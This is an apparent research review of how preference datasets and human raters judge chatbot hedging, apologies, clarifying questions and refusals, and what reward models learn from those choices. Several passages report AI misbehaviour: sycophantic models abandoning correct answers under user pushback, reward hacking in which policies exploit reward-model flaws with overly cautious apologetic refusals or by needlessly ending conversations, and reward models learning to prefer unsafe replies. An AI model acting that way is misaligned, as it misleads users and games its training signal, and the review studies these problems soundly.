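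The label also depends on what the rater knows. If one reply corrects an earlier mistake and apologises while the other ignores it, a rater who missed the mistake might well prefer the second, and training would then reward leaving mistakes uncorrected. Sen and Lee cite a somewhat encouraging experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues, in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none.

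### Why an empty apology can still work

Magnus and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Who's Sorry Now*, argue that a chatbot's apology is at most a rote one, however elaborate its wording. A bank's on-hold message has at most four of the twelve features of an apology on Nick Smith's list. A chatbot's apology may mention sympathy and reform, but the chatbot feels no sorrow, has no sincere intention and cannot commit itself to doing better. Smith treats his list as an ideal, not a set of requirements, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments to show that these are not apologies at all.

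The first argument is that apologising is an act, like an umpire calling a play, and takes more than producing the right sentence. An apology expresses a first-person attitude towards someone, whereas a chatbot writes "I" because people do so in its training text. The second argument is about moral standing. An apology repairs a relationship when each side recognises the other as accountable and the offender can credibly promise to change. Many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it, and if later answers improve, it isn't because of a decision the apology expressed. Chatbots also tend to apologise whether or not a complaint is justified.

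Some philosophers defend treating a chatbot's factual claims as make-believe testimony because the pretence helps people learn about the world, just as stargazers can use Orion's belt to find a patch of sky without believing in Orion. Magnus and colleagues reply that pretending a chatbot is sorry only produces more fiction about the chatbot.

They accept that users may respond anyway, and cite the theory that people apply social rules to computers with human-like traits. The results of *Who's Sorry Now* fit this. About two thirds of participants described chatbots in mechanical terms and 30% stressed that they lack emotions, yet participants overall preferred empathic apologies to rote ones. Those who credited chatbots with the least agency were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that kind words make up for a chatbot's lack of a mind, but they did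 not test this explanation.

The best reply to Magnus and colleagues is that an apology can be informative even if the chatbot feels nothing. Users can learn from it that the earlier answer no longer stands, that the fault wasn't theirs, and how to avoid the problem next time. About 7% of those who chose an explanatory apology said that it would help them use the chatbot better. Magnus and colleagues concede much of this point. They accept that users would learn something real by treating the words as an apology if chatbots apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise for correct answers. The remaining dispute is about whether chatbots do apologise in this way.

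### Apologies for correct answers

Chatbot apologies are currently a poor guide to whether the chatbot has changed its claim. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answer questions and then face simulated objections such as "That's completely false." Of the 32,340 replies, 33% contained an explicit apology. The models kept their original claim unchanged in 59% of the replies with an apology and 68% of those without one. They changed or dropped the claim in about 35% of all replies, so seeing an apology should raise a user's estimate of the chance of a change only to about 41%.

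Apologies appeared in 22.5% of replies to mild objections and 42.4% of replies to strong ones. Alnasser and colleagues objected whether or not the first answer was right. About 96% of first answers to factual questions were right, so most apologies in response to objections to those answers probably followed a correct answer.

A chatbot that apologises for the confusion but keeps its correct answer may just be polite, and norms of politeness differ between cultures. Alnasser and colleagues note the risk that users will mistake the apology for a correction and accept an answer the model never reconsidered. They analysed only the replies, so whether people make this mistake remains untested.

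Giving in to a user's challenge is the more serious failure. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when challenged. Newer models vary widely. In tests by Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%.

Users do not necessarily reward a chatbot for standing firm. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared three versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "hard-sycophantic" version was told to put agreement first, and the baseline got neither instruction. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was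 right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%.

About 200 people then each discussed policy questions with one version, and about 200 others each used one version for feedback on emails. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline, so people seem to have penalised the objective version's manner without rewarding extra agreement. But the conversations were about opinions and drafts, not disputes over facts in which the chatbot was clearly right. The experiment also didn't compare replies with and without apologies, so it can't show whether an apology such as "I'm sorry, but it is in fact London" would reduce the penalty.

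Changing position can also count against a chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people had less trust in a chatbot that opposed their views than in one that gave balanced arguments (4.56 against 5.49). But two of them also complained that the opposing chatbot sometimes switched sides, which made it seem unreliable. If raters feel the same way, they may mark a chatbot down both for disagreeing and for backing down.

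### How reward models score apologies

No published study seems to test directly how a reward model scores an apology. The nearest evidence is in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which gives examples of *reward hacking*, where a policy model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Some of the example replies open with "I'm sorry, I cannot", and the paper labels them overly cautious. They suggest that a reward model can favour apologetic refusals, but they do not show whether it favours the apology, the refusal or the safety advice that follows. The examples are hand-picked, so they also do not show how often this happens.

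*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how a polite phrase can be rewarded because it tends to appear in messages that users react to positively. Developers trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users gave to messages. Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training against this reward model, the chatbot used "bye" in up to 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.72% before, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason.

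Whether a reward model favours or penalises "sorry" could depend on what usually accompanies the word. If it mostly appears with successful corrections, the model may learn to favour it. But *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that chatbots apologised most often when denying a request, so the model may instead learn to link the word with refusals, which raters tend to mark down. To isolate the effect of the apology, researchers could score the same correction alone, with an apology, and with a neutral sentence of the same length.

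## What recorded choices in preference datasets show

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which raters judged wording that researchers had chosen to test. Preference datasets are the closest available record of the choices reward models learn from, and most of the people who made those choices weren't thinking about hedges. The datasets are harder to interpret than the experiments, though, because the replies being compared can also differ in other ways.

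### Counting hedges

Zhou and colleagues searched four public datasets that developers had used to train an open-source reward model. Two came from OpenAI and contain comparisons of web-researched answers and of summaries. The third was Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations, usually called HH-RLHF. The fourth was a synthetic set of paired answers to instructions, whose labels may not all be human choices. The researchers marked every text containing a hedge or a strengthener from their list, then compared chosen texts with rejected ones.

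| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contains a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Strengtheners were slightly rarer in the chosen texts than in the rejected ones, although Zhou and colleagues had expected the opposite because chatbots tend to be overconfident. The differences for hedges and strengtheners are both statistically significant but very small. In 10,000 pairs, about 502 rejected texts and 447 chosen ones would contain a hedge. Texts with a hedge were rejected about 53% of the time, and texts with a strengthener about 52%.

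In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Because raters preferred plain texts to strengthened ones, Zhou and colleagues describe a bias against doubt rather than one in favour of certainty. Training a chatbot on these choices would reward it for dropping "I think" but not for adding "I'm certain". The chatbot would still sound confident, as plain statements did in the Marvin game.

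These three gaps are not quite consistent with one another. Hedged and strengthened texts lost to plain ones by about the same margin, so under the Bradley–Terry model they should have similar scores and each win about half of their direct comparisons. The 8% gap between them most likely arises because each comparison draws on a different set of pairs, whose texts also differed in topic, length and quality.

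Accuracy alone could produce a bigger gap than the one in the data. By the earlier calculation from the multiple-choice tests, raters who ignore wording would still favour strengthened answers about 60% of the time, whereas an 8% gap is a split of at most 54 to 46. So the counts are consistent with raters who mildly dislike doubt, but also with raters who don't notice it and only dislike wrong answers.

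The list of hedges causes a further problem because it includes "I don't know", and a reply that opens with that phrase often contains no answer. Raters may reject such a reply for being useless rather than for sounding unsure. Zhou and colleagues built the list from chatbots' answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions. They refined their search patterns over six rounds, until hand checks of 100 samples showed more than 90% accuracy. The most frequent hedges in those answers included "I'm not sure" (2,338 times), "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (1,931), "it is possible" (1,847) and "I don't know" (804). Zhou and colleagues warn that other kinds of text may need a different list.

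Length, by contrast, could lead a simple count to understate the penalty for hedging. Raters tend to choose longer texts, which have more room for a stray "it is possible".

### Finding what separates chosen replies from rejected ones

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for recurring differences between replies in a dataset, without using a word list, and then test which ones predict the raters' choices. They adjust for length.

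They first convert each reply into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting reply B's numbers from reply A's describes how the two differ, though not in a form that anyone can read. To make it readable, they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that has to rebuild the difference from 32 features:

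difference between A and B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a pattern, or feature, that the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z measures how strongly that feature appears in one pair. The z is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. Training leaves only about four of the 32 features active in a typical pair, so the features have to capture differences that recur across many pairs, such as one reply using bullet points while the other uses paragraphs.

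To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes in a phrase how the replies differ. It does this five times with different samples. For each description, a smaller model goes through 300 other pairs and marks which reply fits it better. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks agree best with the feature's values, and they drop the feature if the agreement could be due to chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in each dataset remained.

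Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(raters choose A) = σ(a + bz + cℓ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry model, and ℓ is the difference in word count between the replies. The term cℓ accounts for any preference for long or short replies, so b measures how much the feature matters when the replies are the same length.

Movva and colleagues report a change in win rate, which is how much more often a reply wins when it has the feature than when its rival does. A change of −14% means that a reply with the feature wins about 43% of the time and loses 57% against an equally long rival without it, a gap of about 0.28 in Bradley–Terry scores. If a reward model learned exactly this gap, training a chatbot on that model with β = 0.1, as in the rice example, would make the disfavoured reply about 17 times less likely relative to its rival.

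As a check, the researchers compared the features with explanations that some raters had written for their choices. At least one of the pair's active features matched the rater's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly picked inactive features.

### What raters chose in each dataset

The researchers applied this method to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and PRISM, which were mentioned earlier. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' replies. Community Alignment contains choices among four replies to conversations about values. In the Reddit data, people rather than chatbots wrote the replies, and other users' upvotes determined which one counts as chosen. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety.

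| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | Pairs where the replies differ on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7% | 24% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10% | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% | 22% |
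| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21% | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1% (not significant) | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives definite guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9% | 12% |
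| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3% | 12% |

Raters penalize replies most heavily for withholding something. Replies lost comparisons when they expressed uncertainty instead of answering, and lost by more when they refused outright. PRISM's largest positive effect fits this pattern. An informative answer of several sentences, rather than a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, raised the win rate by 44%.

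Reddit users favoured unqualified answers, but PRISM raters disliked both firm opinions and refusals to give one. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, so a definite reply often meant taking a side. Movva and colleagues conclude that these raters wanted replies that engage with the subject and keep some balance. Neutral discussion of religion and a neutral, non-partisan tone each raised the win rate by 9%, which supports this conclusion. However, leaving out one side's arguments had no effect, so raters may have cared more about tone than about hearing both sides.

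Raters in Community Alignment did not penalize "it depends" answers. The lack of a penalty is informative because 29 of the 31 named features in that dataset did predict choices. One rater preferred a reply that described the language level needed for a job as varying by role, and complained that a rival reply was "too strict". This kind of answer gives the reader something to act on, unlike "I'm not sure".

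### Whether raters dislike the doubt itself

As their names show, the features each combine different kinds of reply. "Expresses uncertainty or deflects" covers replies that answer with a hedge, replies that dodge the question and replies based on a misunderstanding of it. Someone who only wanted an answer would reject most of these, regardless of how they felt about hedged wording.

The feature for tentative language in PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest to measuring hedging alone. Its effect was +3%, which is almost certainly too small to count as a real preference. Nine of that dataset's 16 features had effects of 7% or more, but only seven features predicted choices, so at least two of those larger effects did not. The same raters favored definite guidance over replies that hedged or refused, with an effect of 9%. The comparison suggests that refusals account for much of that preference. It is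 weak evidence about ordinary chat, though, because raters of safety data may like cautious wording for its own sake.

The feature names are also imprecise. In PRISM, one feature named for a neutral tone that avoids first-person opinions raised the win rate by 5%, while another with nearly the same name lowered it by 8%. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading the underlying pairs. A list of traits drawn up in advance could include hedging as a separate trait, though it would miss any trait its makers didn't think of. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) uses such a list, with Gemini 2.5 Flash marking personality traits in replies from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref.

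HH-RLHF provides the main evidence that raters penalise uncertainty, but it is also the dataset that the features explain worst. On a measure of prediction where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, a full reward model scored 0.789 on HH-RLHF and the features scored 0.587, which is 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. On LMArena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement. The named features therefore miss much of what made HH-RLHF raters choose one reply over another, and hedging may be a proxy for some of it. Zhou and colleagues also counted hedges in HH-RLHF, one of their four datasets, so the two analyses partly describe the same choices.

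Even a large drop in win rate may not show that raters dislike a trait in general. Replies in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability had a 34% lower win rate, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For example, a user who wanted elegant outfits for a formal event got advice to rent or buy second-hand. Raters could likewise have rejected hedges only where the hedges were out of place.

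A reward model may not learn that distinction. Movva and colleagues accept that their features may not cause the raters' choices, but point out that a model can still learn from the correlation. They flag expressions of uncertainty in HH-RLHF as a particular risk. The raters may have had nothing against hedges and only wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid expressing any doubt.

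Movva and colleagues also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, where a hedge matters most. They did so because correctness could dominate raters' choices and embeddings are unlikely to encode it. The effects in the table therefore come mostly from advice, opinions and creative writing, and can't show whether raters reward hedging on a wrong answer or punish it on a right one.

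How developers collect replies also limits what a dataset can show, because raters can only express a preference about something that varies. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instructions for starting a conversation. PRISM then drew its replies from many models at settings that produce varied output, so they differed in tone and in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment took all four replies from one model, prompted to express diverse values, and they differed mostly in content. A penalty for refusing can therefore easily appear in PRISM but is unlikely to appear in Community Alignment. Raters also differ from one another, so an average near zero can hide strong preferences in both directions.

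Instructions to raters vary between projects too. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, if a question is ambiguous, rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the reply that addresses the problem. A reply isn't marked down for declining to name the winner of Euro 2024 if it correctly explains that its knowledge ends before the tournament. Other rules work against hedging. Raters who consider two replies tied should slightly prefer the shorter one, so if the only difference is a harmless "I think", the reply without it wins. The project also excluded requests for medical, legal and financial advice, where users may most need to know about uncertainty.

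### Clarifying questions

The evidence on clarifying questions is mixed. In HH-RLHF, direct advice raised the win rate by 7% and avoiding generic "tell me more" questions raised it by 4%, but specific detail, including well-aimed clarifying questions, raised it by 6%. Raters may therefore dislike generic questions more than questions in general. In LMArena, asking questions or adding caveats before answering lowered the win rate by 4%, but answering at once without any questions also lowered it by 3%. On Reddit, concise advice that didn't ask for clarification raised the win rate by 31%, but asking no follow-up questions lowered it by 9%. Some of the smaller effects are probably noise.

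The method has a particular weakness here because it embeds only the replies, not the prompts. A question needed to clarify an ambiguous request therefore looks much like one that delays an easy answer. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt made little difference to prediction on average, but on HH-RLHF one way of including it raised the measure from 0.647 to 0.674.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual way of collecting choices puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Raters see the conversation so far and compare two candidates for the next message. If one is a complete answer that guesses what the user meant and the other is a clarifying question, a rater might well prefer the guess, even if many users meant something else. The question's value depends on the user's later answer,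 which the rater never sees. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* try to counter this by telling raters that the conversation may continue and that a clarifying question is sometimes the best reply, but raters still have to imagine what would follow.

Zhang and colleagues propose that raters answer the chatbot's clarifying question and see its final reply before choosing. For example, "When did the £20 note come out?" has three readings because the Bank of England issued several series of the note. If three users each have a different series in mind, a direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 1/3. A clarifying question that leads to the right date for everyone scores 3/3 and becomes the chosen reply. If all three users meant the same series and both replies got them the right date, the scores would tie, and the direct answer would be chosen because it saves a turn.

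The researchers tested this idea with simulated users, based on two collections of search questions for which human annotators had already recorded the acceptable answers. They trained three small language models on labels made this way and on standard labels, then tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The new labels improved F1, a score that combines how many of a system's answers are right with how many of the expected answers it finds, by 4% to 5%. In a separate test, they improved the models' decisions about when to ask by 3%.

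These gains show that training on the labels helped with ambiguous questions, but not that people like being asked clarifying questions. The simulated users always cooperated, and an extra turn counted against a reply only in a tie. Zhang and colleagues didn't try the two labelling methods with human raters, so it also remains a guess that ordinary raters choose presumptuous answers because they see just one turn.

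*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* supports the guess indirectly, because its annotators compared whole exchanges and usually preferred the clarifying question to the list of answers. All three annotators chose the question for 23 of the 100 prompts and the list for only five. They agreed on the list only when the prompt had three readings or fewer, but they agreed on the question for some prompts with many more. Those who chose the question found it concise and easy to use, while those who chose the list found it more specific and clearer.

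This looks like the opposite of the HH-RLHF result, but here the prompts were all known to be ambiguous, the questions offered specific options to choose from, and the annotators could take the eventual answer into account. Any of these differences could explain why a clarifying question did better.

### Refusals and flipped labels

How raters judge refusals depends heavily on the dataset. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's win rate by 14%, and in PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34%. In LMArena, by contrast, Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one chatbot had usually refused a toxic request correctly while the other had written the sexual or harmful content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the reply with that content.

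Several of the losing replies opened with "I apologize, but" or "I'm sorry, but I can't", so a reward model could learn from these votes to link apologies with refusals.

Dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain the votes. Replies that avoided sexual descriptions also had a 14% lower win rate, and a gap remained after the 8.8% of pairs containing an explicit refusal were excluded. Some voters evidently wanted the content itself, so the −31% for refusing reflects both annoyance at being refused and a preference for the other reply's content.

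Developers often combine datasets, and a reward model trained on both HH-RLHF and LMArena would be trained on contradictory preferences about when to refuse. Movva and colleagues tried correcting the LMArena labels. They ranked the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of the strongest cases. They trained a small reward model on the original data and others on the corrected versions, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the best reply the highest score.

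The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe replies fairly consistently. Flipping just 1,000 well-chosen labels raised the score to 46.2%, though the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Scores on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

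The same correction also changes the chatbots' rankings. LMArena turns its votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 labels flipped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Voters' dislike of correct refusals had evidently lowered some models' ratings considerably.

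Zhou and colleagues suggest that swapping labels might also reduce the bias against hedges, but warn that it could introduce new biases. Swapping would be harder to do well for hedges than for refusals. A reader can usually tell from the request and the two replies whether a refusal was justified, but judging a hedge requires knowing whether the answer was right, and the embeddings used to identify the refusals are a poor guide to that. Flipping every pair in which a hedged reply lost would reward useful warnings about wrong answers, but also needless doubt about correct answers and "I don't know" in reply to easy questions.

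## Differences between languages, countries and individual raters

Most of the people in the studies so far judged replies in English, and most of the results are averages over many raters. Research on other languages suggests that a hedge doesn't mean the same thing to everyone, but a company that trains a chatbot on those averages and releases it worldwide is assuming that it largely does. Individual raters also vary, and some score the same reply very differently from one occasion to the next.

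### Hedging out of politeness

In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) use cross-cultural pragmatics, the study of how people in different cultures use and interpret language, to contrast American and Japanese offices. American employees tend to make direct requests and give frank feedback. Japanese employees tend to write to their supervisors indirectly, because a flat refusal can seem brusque or presumptuous. If someone asks whether a report will be ready by five, an American might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague might answer "It is possible" to signal hesitation. American workers sometimes mistake this kind of answer for agreement.

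*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) lists similar habits as markers of indirectness, such as framing a refusal as a consultation or expressing disagreement as thanks. A rater who knows these conventions might recognise a clear refusal in a reply that another rater finds evasive.

People also hedge factual statements more in some languages than in others. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite linguistic studies in which English and French speakers mostly used moderate expressions such as "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers routinely hedged, and German and Mandarin speakers used more expressions of certainty.

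Where people hedge out of courtesy, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. Suppose people are unsure of half the things they say. In one language, they hedge 80% of the claims they are unsure of and 10% of the claims they are sure of, so a hedged claim is doubtful 89% of the time. In another language, they hedge 90% of the claims they are unsure of and, to be polite, 60% of the claims they are sure of, so a hedged claim is doubtful only 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% for claims in general. A reader is therefore right to give hedges less weight in the second language.

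### How often models hedge in five languages

Chatbots rarely mark how sure they are unless asked, so Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, to do so while answering the same 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt included ten sample answers that crowdworkers had written in the prompt's language, five expressing certainty and five expressing doubt. Three people per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's wording from 1 to 7. The researchers counted expressions rated 1 or 2 as hedges, those rated 6 or 7 as strengtheners, and the rest as moderate.

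Although the samples were evenly split, GPT-4o's answers broadly followed the habits linguists describe. About 4% of its English answers and 9% of its French ones contained a hedge, compared with 59% of its Japanese ones. Strengtheners appeared in 42% of English answers, 53% of German ones and 80% of Mandarin ones.

These percentages exclude answers in which the model ignored the instruction to add a marker. GPT-4o followed the instruction in 77% of its Japanese answers but only 29% of its English ones and 23% of its Mandarin ones, so the English and Mandarin figures describe a minority of answers. The percentages also depend on how the raters of each language classified the markers. The raters of Japanese counted the sentence ending that usually translates as "I think" as a hedge, while the raters of French and German counted "je pense que" and "ich denke" as moderate. This difference in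 classification may explain part of the gap between Japanese and the European languages.

### Bilingual readers and overreliance

To test how people respond to these expressions, Rathi and colleagues adapted the Marvin game. They recruited 45 advanced speakers of both French and English, 45 of German and English, and 45 of Japanese and English. Each person judged 30 answers in each of their two languages, again from the opening words alone. Because the same people answered in both languages, a gap between someone's English and Japanese choices can't come from Japanese speakers being more trusting in general. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few hedges in it.

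They then combined people's reliance with the models' mistakes. For each language, they multiplied the share of strengthened answers that people relied on by the share of a model's strengthened answers that were wrong. The product, which they call *overreliance risk*, estimates how often a strongly worded answer is both wrong and believed. For GPT-4o in Japanese, the calculation is

0.7891 × 0.1485 = 0.117, or about 12 in every 100 strengthened answers.

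| Language | Strengthened answers that people relied on | GPT-4o's strengthened answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

People relied on hedged answers significantly more often in Japanese than in English, as one would expect if Japanese readers treat some hedges as courtesy. They also relied more on moderate and strengthened answers in Japanese. Readers may judge a marker against what is normal in the language, which would explain all of these differences. Where hedging is routine, a hedge would be weak evidence of doubt and a strengthener would be unusually strong evidence of certainty. The experiment doesn't test this explanation against others, such as a greater willingness to accept any answer that includes a statement of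 confidence.

The French figure isn't directly comparable to the English rate of 66.3%, which averages all three groups. When Rathi and colleagues compared each person's choices in the two languages, French markers had roughly the same effect as English ones, so the French speakers were probably more cautious in both languages. However, people relied on strengtheners less in German than in English.

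The risk in Japanese is almost 1.6 times the risk in English, mostly because GPT-4o's strengthened answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese. People also relied on strengthened answers 1.19 times as often. The error rates will become outdated fastest, since newer models answer such questions more accurately.

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the larger number of hedges in Japanese does not protect users, because readers discount them. The risk figure alone can't establish this, since it covers only strengthened answers and doesn't account for how often a model gives them. Strengtheners made up 42% of GPT-4o's marked answers in English, so about 3.1% of marked answers would be strengthened, wrong and believed. In Japanese they made up at most 41%, so at most 4.8% would be. A full comparison would also count the wrong answers that people believed despite a hedge.

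Participants in this experiment did not say which of two replies they preferred, so the reliance rates don't show whether Japanese raters would score hedged replies less harshly. They might, because they are used to hedges, but they might equally prefer a chatbot to be blunter than a colleague.

### Apology as courtesy

Apologies, too, are more routine in some cultures than in others. In *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States in Uses of "Apology"*, 152 people wrote an email asking for a favour. More of the Japanese writers apologised, and more of the Americans expressed thanks. These apologies couldn't be admissions of error, because the writers hadn't done anything wrong yet.

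Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011) hypothesised in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies* that Americans understand an apology as a way of assigning blame. *The role of apology beliefs for apology tendencies across cultures* describes a different view in East Asian cultures, where an apology expresses remorse, sympathy and a commitment to harmony more than moral accountability. If raters differ in this way, "I'm sorry for the confusion" could make a chatbot seem at fault to one rater and considerate to another. No published study seems to have tested this with chatbot replies.

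The translation experiment by Tenzer and colleagues comes closer, because native speakers rated text that a language model had written. American employees wrote five emails to a supervisor, including a request for more time, a refusal and an apology for sending the wrong data. GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese with three different prompts. The first contained only an instruction to translate. The second described the email as written by a subordinate in the United States to a Japanese supervisor and called for a suitably polite tone. The third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette, including the advice that subordinates apologise more often when they impose on a superior.

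A researcher and a Japanese native speaker then counted devices that soften a message. The English emails contained no *apology-prefaces*, which are short apologies placed before a request or an objection, as in "I will humbly impose trouble on you, but". The three sets of translations contained two, three and two. Self-deprecating phrases, such as "my failure to check properly", did not appear in the English emails but appeared one, one and three times in the translations. The translations' directness hardly changed as the prompts grew more detailed, although the researchers had expected it to fall steadily.

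Fifty native Japanese speakers rated how appropriate each translation's politeness, directness and formality were on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 for the second and 5.83 for the third. Both of the more detailed prompts scored higher than the plain one, but the difference between those two could be chance. The prompts also changed names, titles and honorifics, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the apologies. The experiment shows that Japanese readers prefer text adapted to Japanese conventions. It doesn't show that they like apologies more than Americans do, because no American group read equivalent English versions. Readers may also expect less deference from a chatbot answering a question than from an employee writing to a boss.

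### Raters in five countries

Community Alignment is the best dataset for comparing raters from different countries on ordinary chatbot replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026) hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. The raters made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. HH-RLHF's choices came from 115 raters and were all in English.

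At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the dataset, and the median rater took part in 26 conversations, which helps to separate a rater's taste from the effect of a particular prompt. Differences between raters could explain some of the conflicts between datasets described earlier, but most datasets contain too little information about individual raters to check.

In a separate survey, the same researchers asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice. Opinions varied widely within every country. Replies from 21 language models to the same prompts in English varied far less, and matched the preferences of only 41% of the people. A company would therefore miss large disagreements if it used one country's raters to represent all its users, or if it assumed that everyone in a country has the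 same preferences.

Movva and colleagues used Community Alignment to measure how much individual raters disagree about each feature of a reply. They took the formula for the probability that raters choose reply A and gave every rater a separate weight:

P(rater r chooses A) = σ(a + b_r z + cℓ)

As before, z measures how much more of the feature reply A has, and ℓ is the difference in length. The weight b_r is positive if rater r likes the feature and negative if they dislike it. The researchers assume that these weights follow a bell curve around an average b, with a standard deviation τ (tau). Raters differ widely on a feature with a large τ.

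Raters disagreed most about layout. On average they disliked paragraphs where a list was possible (b = −0.37), but τ was 0.42, which means that about 18% of raters preferred the paragraphs. No other feature had a τ above 0.22.

The feature closest to hedging, an answer that depends on the user's preferences and circumstances, had almost no effect on average. Raters with opposite tastes could have cancelled each other out, but the feature is in neither the five most divisive (τ of 0.21 or more) nor the five least divisive (0.08 or less), so its τ must lie between 0.08 and 0.21. At the upper end, a rater one standard deviation more favourable than average would choose a reply with clearly more of the feature (z = 1) about 55% of the time, and a rater equally far below average would choose it about 45% of the time. Raters do seem to differ a little in their taste for such answers, but not enough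 to form opposing groups.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether preferences varied with country, age, gender, education or politics, and several did. For example, raters from different countries differed over replies that recommend traditional, cautious choices, and men and women differed over lists. Raters of different political leanings differed most over cultural or spiritual reflections. No feature that describes hedged or non-committal wording, including the "it depends" feature, appears among the significant differences for any of these groups. The feature about cautious choices concerns what a reply advises, not how sure it sounds.

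This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers removed all non-English prompts before the analysis, which discarded the conversations where differences between languages would appear. Their test for group differences was also strict, to limit false positives across many features, so it could have missed real differences. There is little other evidence on gender. *Mind the Style* (2026) reports exploratory signs that men and women differ in how sensitive they are to a chatbot's social manner, but warns against assigning a style by gender and suggests letting users choose.

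### Raters who disagree with themselves

Comparing groups of raters makes sense only if each rater has a preference to compare. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect one. They borrow two ideas from survey research. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion, perhaps given to be cooperative. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so different wording or timing might have changed the answer. They also warn that raters may read the instructions differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive.

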